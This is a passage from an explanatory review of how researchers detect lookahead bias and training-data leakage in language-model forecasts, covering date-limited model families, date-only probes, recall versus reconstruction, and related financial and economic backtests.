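The wording of the questions matters too. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics preprints, which are common in training data. They tested eight models on questions from papers published before and after their cutoffs. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points after the cutoff.

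The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of similar papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 45.1 to 41.5 percent after its cutoff, and Llama 3.1 405B's fell from 48.1 to 42.9 percent. Three newer models, tested on blanks from the same collection of papers as the theorem questions, declined by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. When the researchers reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, the clear decline that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown on the originals disappeared.

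Their explanation is that a model can't easily connect a rewritten question with the text it read. To test this, they used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced how the model handled a question. The source paper was the most influential document 77.5 percent of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5 percent of the time for rewritten ones. The difference is large, though the sample is small. This experiment can't show whether accuracy falls after a cutoff, since the model had trained on all 40 papers.

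The decline on fill-in-the-blank questions may not come entirely from memorisation either. Lazaridou and colleagues found that models predict later articles less well than earlier ones even when trained on neither, and filling in a missing word is a similar task.

Steady accuracy on rewritten questions therefore doesn't show that a model never saw the material. The score could still be fair if the model gained nothing from having seen it. In Zhang and Stadie's formula, rewriting a question reduces the pull w, which also reduces the inflation in the score.

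Rewriting is less likely to help with forecasting questions, because a question about who will win an election has to name the election, whereas a new story can disguise a programming puzzle. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points after its cutoff on the rewritten questions, compared with 7.6 points on the originals.

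## What do models trained to stop at a fixed date show?

Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is the most direct way to find out how it forecasts without having read the outcomes. If the training text stops at the end of 2013, the model can be tested on almost thirteen years of elections, recessions and company news.

The drawback is that somebody has to train the whole model, so the existing ones are small.

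### Yearly families

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT, a family of 26 models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The researchers trained the 1999 model on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers published before 2000, going through them about three times. They then continued training that model on text from 2000, saved a copy, continued with text from 2001, and so on. The later years added 65 billion tokens. The first version of the family used models with 124 million parameters, and a later version used models with 1.5 billion.

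Training each year's model from the previous year's takes little compute, because each new model needs only one more year of text. But the 2024 model has also had more training than the 1999 model, so the two differ in more than their cutoff dates.

*DatedGPT* avoids that problem. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained its twelve models separately from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of data, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016, so dating old pages too late doesn't leak information from after the cutoff.

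The cutoffs were checked by measuring each model's perplexity on news headlines about listed companies from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity turned upward around its cutoff and then rose steadily, and the other models did the same around theirs. For ordinary models, the same method can be off by years, as it was for RedPajama. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists an estimated cutoff of September 2018 for OLMo 2 7B, whose data ran until December 2023.

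*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents PIT ("point-in-time"), the largest family of yearly models. The larger version has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens in date order, with a model saved for each year from 2013 to 2024.

### A lower bound on forecast accuracy

A second paper by ChronoGPT's developers, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to follow instructions and uses it to judge whether news headlines were favorable or unfavorable for a company's shares. A simulated strategy bought shares after favorable news and sold them short after unfavorable news from January 2007 to July 2023, always using the previous year's model. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.95. Two ordinary models, Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did better, with ratios of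 1.53 and 1.76.

The ordinary models may have benefited from reading about later events, but they are also larger and were trained on far more text. He and colleagues therefore treat 0.95 as a conservative lower bound, arguing that a model as capable as Llama that had never read about the outcomes should do at least as well as ChronoGPT. Since 0.95 is 54 percent of 1.76 and 62 percent of 1.53, at least that much of the apparent predictability would remain without leakage.

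This argument holds only if a more capable model predicts returns better, which is not reliably true. In DatedGPT's tests on a different set of headlines, the version of PIT-4B trained to follow instructions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.86, while DatedGPT's had 3.20, despite having a third of the parameters and training on a tenth as much text. Neither model's training data covered the outcomes. The percentages also depend heavily on the comparison model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 0.38 in the ChronoGPT study, so the same division would imply that 250 percent of its predictability survives.

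The Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is also imprecise. Measured over sixteen and a half years, it has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.4, which still excludes zero. The result is good evidence that headlines contain some information about the next day's returns that a model can use without remembering those returns, but it does not show what share of a larger model's performance does not depend on memory.

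### What a model gains from having read about the period

Because DatedGPT's models share a design and differ mainly in their dates, they allow a closer comparison. Yan and colleagues asked the models to classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company. For each headline, they had one rating from the previous year's model, which could not know the outcome, and one from the 2024 model, whose training covered nearly the whole period. They then estimated

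next-day return = β₁ × honest rating + β₂ × (2024 rating − honest rating) + error

together with adjustments for each company and each day. If β₂ is positive, the 2024 model adds something that the honest rating lacks. For DatedGPT, a typical difference between the two ratings (one standard deviation) went with an extra return of 26.4 basis points, or 0.264 percent, in a day. Yan and colleagues call this the lookahead premium. For PIT-4B before instruction training it was 40.1 basis points, and for ChronoGPT it was indistinguishable from zero.

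But β₂ can be positive without any lookahead. Two analysts rating headlines in 2015 can't know the future, yet a regression that uses both sets of ratings will predict returns better than one that uses either set alone, because the analysts misread different headlines. The 2024 model's rating is also a second reading of the same headline, so part of the 26.4 would probably appear even without lookahead. Replacing the 2024 model with the 2013 one, whose training data includes nothing from later years, would show how much a second reading adds.

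Comparing each rating's predictive power separately gives a much smaller difference. A one-standard-deviation change in DatedGPT's honest rating was associated with a return of 28.3 basis points, compared with 33.0 for the 2024 model's rating. The Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Some of that rise could come from the 2024 model being slightly better at reading, since it averaged 41.8 on general language tests and the 2013 model averaged 39.4. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely because PIT's honest models performed about equally well in every year after 2014.

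Two other studies found little or no benefit from later knowledge. In the first ChronoGPT paper, a related model called ChronoBERT, whose training cutoff always came before the news it was given, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. The far larger Llama 3.1 had 4.90, and the difference was not significant. Kelly and colleagues found that portfolios from versions of PIT-4B trained only on earlier text performed about as well as those from the final version, which was trained on text from the whole period.

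These two studies turned each article into a list of numbers and fitted a separate statistical model to predict returns from those numbers. In DatedGPT's test, the language models gave the verdict themselves, so a memorized outcome could affect the answer more directly. That may explain why PIT-4B appeared to benefit from later knowledge in one study but not in the other. ChronoGPT may also be too weak to have memorized much.

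### Surprise in bits per byte

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They could use the ninety-five years of later events to look at how a model's anticipation of events changes as those events get further from its cutoff.

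They measured how surprising the model found short descriptions of things that happened. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, its surprise is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For a whole description,

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length in bytes

The ten characters of "war begins" take up ten bytes. If the model gives "war" a probability of 1/8 and then "begins" (with the space before it) 1/16, the total is 3 + 4 = 7 bits, or 0.7 bits per byte. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable.

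Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This may be because knowledge of the world in 1930 helps less and less with later events until, after a few decades, it hardly helps at all. They call this work an early attempt.

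Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913* with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They compared several models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before the cutoff | Bits per byte, events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
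| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Because the cutoffs differ, a tester could compare two of the models on an event when only one could have been trained on text about it.

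### New events or new words?

Bits per byte measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which is different from the probability it assigns to the event described. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have expected another European war but could not have guessed the names of its generals. A model like talkie would assign a low probability to a description that mentions Eisenhower, even if it assigned a very high probability to the war. The same is true of descriptions that use words such as "astronaut" or name countries that did not yet exist.

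TypewriterLM's test has another problem, because the scored text includes the year. Numbers like 1964 are rare in books from before 1913, so the date alone adds some surprise. If it adds eight bits, it raises the score of an 80-byte description by 0.1 bits per byte, more than a quarter of the 0.369 rise in the table.

Surprise also began to rise for events shortly before the cutoffs, which the training data could in principle have covered. This may be because the data contained little about them. TypewriterLM was trained almost entirely on books, and few books published by 1913 would have discussed the events of 1911.

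Luo and colleagues provide separate evidence that wording matters. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the questions in the style of the 1800s. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while a modern model's, Qwen3-4B's, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the rewriting can't simply have made the questions easier or harder.

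In the event test, Llama 3.1's surprise stayed roughly flat for events from 1700 onwards and fell slightly for recent decades, so descriptions of later events are not harder for every model. But Llama's training text covered the events and used the modern vocabulary, so its results can't show which of the two the older models were missing.

The rise in Llama's surprise after 2023 is more informative, because English has hardly changed since then. It suggests that surprise can rise sharply without much new vocabulary. However, only 38 events fell after Llama's cutoff, and its training data may have included the Wikipedia sentences for the earlier events, which would make those sentences unusually easy to predict.

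Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie as a closer control. It has the same design and used the same amount of computing, but it was trained on recent web text. Talkie did worse on average than the twin on standard tests of language, arithmetic and knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, which shows that unfamiliar subject matter lowers the scores of a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects. The comparison did not cover the event descriptions.

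A tester could remove most of the vocabulary problem by comparing sentences made of the same words, such as "Japan attacks the United States" and "The United States attacks Japan". All of these words appear in the training data of a model trained up to 1930. If the model consistently assigned a higher probability to the true sentence in each pair, that would be much better evidence of anticipation than the average surprise of the true sentences alone.

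### Later text in old books

A training cutoff is reliable only if the documents are dated correctly. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may have a preface from a 1960 edition, and that library catalogs sometimes list the wrong year. Scanning adds more recent text, such as library stamps and the words "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues also found that modern transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

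Talkie's developers trained a filter to remove documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, although he took office in 1933, after the model's cutoff. The final version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues found one way that later text entered TypewriterLM's training data. For journals and other series, the library's date can be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so volumes describing the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed a filter meant to exclude text from after 1913. An early version of the model generated an explanation that the act had abolished segregation.

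To estimate how much later information had leaked into the training text, they asked the models about 1,744 of the events and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite check whether each answer added correct information to the description in the question. One version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6 percent of events after its cutoff, or about seven, and for only 20.3 percent of earlier events, so it fails to recall most of what it was trained on. If it recalls leaked events equally often, about 3 percent of the later events had reached its training text. The true figure could be higher, since an event that leaked through one or two volumes is harder to recall than one that hundreds of books discuss. Some correct details could also be lucky guesses.

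Training a model to hold a conversation can also leak later knowledge, because developers usually use examples written by modern models. TypewriterLM and DatedGPT both limit this by allowing only answers made of words from an old source document, plus common function words. ChronoGPT instead used GPT-4.1 to reject any example that seemed to require knowledge from after 1999. When asked to complete sentences about presidents and major events, the ChronoGPT models got 143 of 163 right for years within their training data and none for later years. This makes widespread leakage unlikely, but such a short test could easily miss a few leaked documents.

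Leaked text from after the cutoff makes later events less surprising to a model, so it can't explain why talkie's measured surprise rose after 1930. But it does cast doubt on apparent successes. According to The Decoder, talkie predicted that a second world war was unlikely but listed China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The answer may reflect tensions already visible in 1930, or text about later events may have leaked into the training data.

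### From small models to leading ones

None of these models is close in capability to the systems whose forecasts people want to evaluate. The table gives their HellaSwag scores, with three ordinary models for comparison. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Cutoff year | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 49.8% |
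| ChronoGPT | 2024 | 1.5 | 43.9% |
| DatedGPT | 2024 | 1.3 | 53.2% |
| PIT-4B | 2024 | 4 | 72.2% |
| GPT-2 XL (released in 2019) | 2019 | 1.6 | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2024 | 4 | 76.0% |

The scores come from several papers, whose results for GPT-2 XL differ by about 2 points, so small differences mean little. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but does only about as well. If a model at this level fails to anticipate an event, a good forecaster may still have been able to foresee it, so the failure is almost no evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could have worked out without having read the answer.

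Kelly and colleagues reply that the gap comes mostly from scale, not the date limit. PIT-4B's results partly support this. It comes within 4 points of Gemma 3 4B on HellaSwag, but across seven such tests it averages 58.1 percent against Gemma's 69.2, and Gemma is also a small model. Yan and colleagues say they aim only to measure lookahead, not to replace leading models, and that small models are enough to measure it with statistical significance. That is reasonable, but a leading model may have memorized far more than a small one, so the size of the effect may differ.

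Levine and colleagues plan to scale up and estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Because text from that period is finite, a model trained on it may never match a current one. For cutoffs in the 2010s and 2020s, the main obstacle is cost, since the web collection PIT used contains 15 trillion tokens.

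Zhang and Stadie define leakage as the difference between a model and an otherwise identical one trained without the later text. For a leading model, only the developer could build the second model, at roughly the cost of training the first again. An outside tester who uses ChronoGPT or PIT-4B instead faces the weak-control problem, because part of any difference in scores reflects ability rather than leakage. These small models are more useful for measuring how many answers a model can get right without any memory of them. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used date-limited models this way in *Reading or Remembering?*, and the models reached an AUC of up to 0.64 on past economic growth they could not have read about.

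## Is a correct answer about an event recall or reconstruction?

Suppose a model correctly answers that the mayor in the earlier example won the election of 15 March 2026. If its training text included the result, the answer may be *recall*, a memory of the outcome. If not, the answer is *reconstruction*, meaning the model reached it without having seen the outcome. Both kinds of answer can be worded identically, so a tester needs another way to tell them apart.

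### Being right without having seen the outcome

A model with a training cutoff of 31 December 2025 and no search tool can answer a question about 2026 correctly in at least six ways.

| Route to the right answer | Example |
|---|---|
| The last known state persists | Asked who governed a state in March 2026, the model names the person who held the office in December. |
| A base rate | Asked whether the House passed a particular bill introduced in January 2026, the model says no, because the House passes few bills. |
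| A schedule | Asked where the 2026 Winter Olympics opened, the model says Milan, which the organizers had announced years earlier. |
| An outcome settled in all but name | Asked whether two companies merged in January 2026, the model says yes, because shareholders and regulators had approved the deal by Christmas. |
| Inference from earlier signs | Asked who won the mayoral election, the model names the sitting mayor, who was twelve points ahead in a December poll. |
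| Luck | Asked which of two evenly matched tennis players won a semi-final, the model picks one. |

A model can reach the same answer in several ways. It could name the mayor because of the poll, because sitting mayors usually win, or because the only serious rival had withdrawn. People who ask whether a model can forecast usually mean whether it can infer events from earlier signs, but good human forecasters also rely on base rates and schedules.

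A model may also reconstruct an event that its training data covered. In *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet which economic reports the government had already published on a given day. For a day in early January 2015, the model's answer wrongly included the December employment report. That report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but the government published it a week later. The model apparently applied the usual schedule, although its training data ran until April 2024 and could have included the true date.

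### Recall as an excess

If a model's knowledge really ends at its cutoff and no later information reaches it through the question or a search, every correct answer about a later event is a reconstruction. That includes the few correct answers models gave to LLMLagBench's questions about events after their cutoffs. Correct answers about events before the cutoff are a mix of recall and reconstruction.

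Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of the earlier questions and reconstructs the rest, and that a share g of its reconstructions are right. Then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × g

and therefore

r = (accuracy − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If the model gets 80 percent of yes/no questions right and its reconstructions are right half the time, g is 0.5 and r is 0.6, so it recalled the answers to 60 percent of the questions. If its reconstructions are right 70 percent of the time, r falls to 0.33. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the model may have recalled nothing.

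The tester can't observe g or the honest loss, but she can estimate g by asking the same questions of a memory-free model, one whose training text ends before the outcomes. Recall is the tested model's score above this estimate, though a weak comparison model makes recall look larger than it is.

### Asking about economic growth with only a date

Economists use language models to interpret statements by central banks. A model interpreting a statement from 2021 may have been trained on text showing that inflation rose in 2022. To test for recall of such outcomes, Arunkumar and colleagues used a *date-only probe*, a question that gives a date and no other evidence. They asked whether the first official estimate of US economic growth was above or below 2 percent for each quarter from 2000 to 2024.

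The answers were scored by AUC, which here is the chance that a model leans more towards "above" for a random quarter with growth above 2 percent than for a random quarter with growth below 2 percent. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Outcomes its training text could cover | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the previous year's version for each date | None | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
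| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Most | 0.66 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Most | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Most | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Most | 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that chance is the wrong baseline, because models that could not know the outcomes reached an AUC of up to 0.64. However, the model with that score, the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, could have seen text about 47 of the 100 quarters in training. On the other 53, its AUC was 0.59, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 0.73. Other date-limited models still support the conclusion, with AUCs from 0.33 to 0.70 on quarters they could not have known about, although each extreme comes from only about 20 quarters.

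A model can have an AUC well above or below 0.5 without any memory of individual quarters, because strong and weak quarters cluster. Suppose growth was above 2 percent in 28 of 40 quarters in one decade and in 16 of 40 in the next. A model that has no information about individual quarters, but gives "above" a higher probability throughout the first decade than in the second, would have an AUC of about 0.65. If it gave "above" a higher probability in the second decade instead, its AUC would be about 0.35.

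The seven modern models in the study scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six did significantly better than the ChronoGPT versions whose training data predated the outcomes, even after a correction for seven comparisons. This is good evidence that those six models retain some information about past growth.

It is less clear how much the seven models remember. After the same correction, none of them did significantly better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT. The training text of this small model extends beyond the dates of nearly all the outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models remember more than small ones.

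The size of the excess also depends on which memory-free model the tester chooses. On quarters from 2012 onwards, the six modern models led the year-by-year ChronoGPT by 0.15 to 0.24 but the 2011 version by only 0.08 to 0.17, even though neither comparison model's training data could have included those outcomes.

The modern models seem to recall which years were good or bad, not individual quarters. When the researchers compared quarters within the same year, these models' AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, none significantly above chance. But few years had both strong and weak quarters, so recall of individual quarters would have been hard to detect.

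A second probe shows that a tester without a memory-free model for comparison could wrongly attribute high scores to memory. The researchers gave the date of a change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate and asked whether the rate had gone up or down. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. DatedGPT, using only versions trained before each decision, scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it could be asked about. The researchers don't know what pattern it was using, since predicting that the rate would move in the same direction as the last change before that year scored only 0.54. They draw no conclusion from this probe.

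### Does the memory improve forecasts?

A model may be able to recall past economic growth without using that information in its forecasts. To test whether the models used it, Arunkumar and colleagues had them rate Federal Reserve documents on matters such as inflation risk. They fed the ratings into a statistical model that estimates the current quarter's growth before the official figure comes out, and made 150 estimates covering 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024.

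If memory helped, ratings from models whose training data could include the outcomes should have produced smaller errors than ratings from the year-by-year ChronoGPT. Their errors ranged from 0.9 percent larger to 3.4 percent smaller. But the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least roughly 9 to 13 percent, so it could not show whether memory helped. The statistical model was also a poor base for the experiment, because its growth estimates were no more accurate than a simple average of past growth.

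### What was in OLMo 2's training text?

OLMo 2's training data is public, so Arunkumar and colleagues could check directly whether this model, one of the modern ones, had been trained on the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes. From each document, they took up to three 14-word passages that had not appeared in any earlier document, and searched the main part of the pretraining data for exact copies.

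They found copies of 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. They found nearly all the short statements (183 of 189 up to 2022), which news outlets often quote, but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes.

An exact copy of a passage in the training text shows that the model could have learned it, but not that the model can recall it. Without an exact copy, the training text may still contain the same information in other words. Even so, counting exact copies is much more informative than membership inference. One membership score separated documents in the training text from others of the same type and year with an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

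### Letting the model answer "unknown"

Arunkumar and colleagues made their models choose between two answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses a date-only probe that also allows "unknown". They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model had to answer from memory alone. They then read off the probabilities it assigned to the three permitted words and calculated

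recall measure = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its share price roughly quadrupled the next day. Llama assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date.

The measure averaged about 0.88 for questions about 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy news coverage of companies. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and the measure stayed below 0.0001 for each of 7,806 questions about 2024.

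This boundary is sharp, but the measure shows how firmly the model commits to an answer, not whether the answer is right. The model's answers did contain some information about returns. A certain "up" went with a return about 0.5 percentage points higher than a certain "down". However, returns in this sample had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference would have been several times larger if the model had known the direction whenever it committed to one. Most of its committed answers were probably guesses.

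Gao, Jiang and Yan then tested whether memory affects forecasts. They had Llama rate news headlines from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), as in DatedGPT's test, and estimated

next-day return = β₁ × rating + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (rating × recall) + error

with adjustments for each company and day. If β₃ is positive, the ratings predict returns better where the model claims to remember the outcome. When the recall measure was 0, moving the rating up one step went with a return 0.14 points higher. When it was 1, the figure was 0.30 points.

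As a check, Gao, Jiang and Yan repeated the analysis for 2024. The ratings still predicted returns, at 0.44 points per step, which is good evidence that Llama can extract useful information from headlines without remembering what happened. The effect of recall was no longer statistically significant, which they take as confirmation that the earlier effect came from memory.

That second result is weak evidence. The recall measure was almost exactly zero for every question about 2024, and with so little variation the regression could hardly have found an effect. The result before the cutoff may also have an explanation other than memory. The model commits most often on heavily covered days, and headlines may move prices more on those days whether or not anyone remembers the outcome. Giving the same headlines to a model with no memory of the outcomes would help settle this. If its ratings also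 predicted returns better on those days, memory would not be the reason.

### Outcomes nobody could have foreseen

If nobody could have worked out the answer in advance, a model can only get it right by recall or luck, so the tester doesn't need a comparison model. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 70B the opening sections of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019. They told it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers, although nobody used it until February 2020. Without the instruction about dates, the share was 12.2 percent.

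No analyst in 2019 could have arrived at that word by reasoning, so it is conclusive evidence of leakage. A more general word is weaker evidence, because a careful analyst might have listed a pandemic as a risk in any year. When the researchers asked about 2019 using calls from late 2018, 2.2 percent of the answers mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak. When they asked about 2020, 8.0 percent did.

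Sarkar and Vafa's second test used elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave Llama 2 the biographies of the top two candidates and asked which was more likely to win. Even in races decided by 0.5 to 2 percent, the model was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. They assume that nobody could have predicted such close races better than chance.

The election test depends on more assumptions than the first one. A close result doesn't mean the race was a toss-up beforehand, since a clear favorite may have barely won. The biographies also came from the website Ballotpedia, whose pages change after elections, so the test is sound only if the text in the prompt didn't reveal who won.

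Tests of this kind can show that information has leaked if a model produces something that nobody could have foreseen. They can't rule out a leak, because the model may remember outcomes that the test did not bring out. They also can't measure how much of a model's accuracy on ordinary, partly predictable questions comes from memory.

### When recall is itself partly reconstruction

Recall and reconstruction are less clearly separate for a number than for an election winner, because a model can partly remember a number. Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for economic growth and 2.6 for growth in industrial production.

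Unemployment and inflation change slowly, so an approximate memory can produce a close answer. Growth varies sharply from quarter to quarter, and Claude missed many of those changes while following the broader booms and recessions. Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, which seemed to recall which years were good but not which quarters. The model may recall that 2009 was a bad year and work out a plausible number from that.

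The model also mixed different versions of the same figure. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure for economic growth, the model's answers were best described as a blend of 59 percent revised figure and 41 percent first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the blend was 66 percent first estimate and 34 percent revised figure. A backtest that relies on the model's recall of past growth therefore includes information from later revisions.

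They also report preliminary evidence that the model's figure for one quarter was biased towards surprises in the next quarter, even when they told it not to use later data.

The boundary between recall and reconstruction was also gradual. Crane and colleagues asked the model for estimates up to early 2027, almost three years past its cutoff, and its answers followed a smooth path. Its written reasoning shows that it had switched to forecasting, but a reader could not have told from the numbers alone where its memory ended. Its errors had already roughly doubled during the year before the cutoff, probably because less had been written about those months.

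Llama's boundary looked much sharper partly because the prompt allowed it to answer "unknown". Crane and colleagues told Claude to give an estimate even when unsure. Requiring an answer mixes reconstructions in with memories. If the model is allowed to refuse, the test may miss things it knows, as in Paleka and colleagues' Biden–Xi example.

In Crane and colleagues' test of publication dates, small errors added up. They covered 13 monthly statistics over 60 weeks and asked about each statistic ten times for every day. For any single statistic, most of the answers treated a figure as published before it was on no more than 7 percent of days. But this happened for at least one statistic on 20.2 percent of days. A model imitating a forecaster on one of those days would have treated data that did not yet exist as available.

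### Invented details and stated confidence

Language models also invent answers and state them as facts, which researchers call *hallucination*. If a user asks by how many points the mayor won in March 2026, the question implies that there is a result. A model with a December cutoff may answer "eight points" in the same tone it would use for an election it had read about. It writes both answers by choosing likely next words, and a plausible margin is a likely continuation whether or not the model has seen the real one, so a fluent answer is not evidence of recall.

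Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tried to separate real memories from invented ones. They gave four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved in 2023 or 2024. They prompted each model to say whether it truly remembered the event, to support any memory with details such as a date or score, and not to make anything up.

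One model correctly answered that Anna Sawai had won the Emmy for best dramatic actress, but gave the date as 22 September instead of 15 September. This one answer can't show whether the model recalled the winner and filled in a likely date, or inferred that she was the favorite and made up the rest.

The researchers scored each claimed memory 0 for a wrong outcome, 0.5 for a right outcome with errors in the supporting details, and 1 if everything was right. The models reported no memory of about 21 to 33 percent of the questions. The claimed memories averaged about 0.9, so the models seldom named the wrong outcome. Another language model checked the details fairly leniently, under instructions to ignore dates that were only days off, and it would have given the Emmy answer full marks.

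The models' stated probabilities tended to be moderate for wrong memories and high for right ones, which helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But they were also high for answers with errors in the details, so they did not separate accurate memories from right answers with invented support.

There is no reason to expect a model's confidence to show whether it recalls an event. A model with a December 2025 cutoff should be almost certain that the 2026 Winter Olympics opened in Milan, although it has not read about the ceremony. A model with a faint memory of a surprising result may still give that result only a 50 percent chance. When Gao, Jiang and Yan added Llama's confidence in its headline ratings to their regression, the effect of their recall measure stayed the same, so confidence and the recall measure were capturing different things.

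Bhaskara and colleagues also argue that false memories harm forecasts more than missing ones. For each question, they looked at how a model had done on the ten most similar questions. Having one wrong memory among the ten instead of a partly correct one was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 higher, compared with 0.007 higher for having no memory in its place.

This is weak evidence about forecasting because the researchers' main analysis of similar questions scored the models on the 2023 and 2024 questions, whose outcomes the models could have read. For questions still open, the researchers could compare the models only with market prices. The link to memory was weaker there, and not significant under one of the three scoring rules. They acknowledge that sparse training data on a subject could cause both poor recall and poor forecasts.

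A model's choice of tense gives one clue about the period its training data covers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* describes how models complete phrases such as "In 2021 there". They switch from "was" to "will" when the year in the phrase is near the end of their training data. Across 13 models, the first year that produced "will" was on average within about ten months of the cutoff. When models were told that it was a different year, they changed their answer about the current year in 94.6 percent of cases but their choice of tense in only 1.7 percent. Tense can help a tester locate a cutoff, but it can't show whether a model recalls a particular event from before it.

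### Results that nobody had published

When a tester holds out events by date, their recency also affects the score. She can avoid this by using results from a familiar period that were never public, such as the confidential case notes in Ludwig and colleagues' example.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, half the participants might read an argument for a policy, and the effect is the difference in average support between them and the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and calculated the predicted effects from those. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4 did at least as well as human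 forecasters.

GPT-4's training data could have included some of the results, but not those that were still in researchers' private files at the training cutoff. According to the economist Bickley, a later version of the study led by Ashokkumar appeared in *Nature*. That version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, has slightly different totals (469 effects from 119,330 participants) and reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the cutoff.

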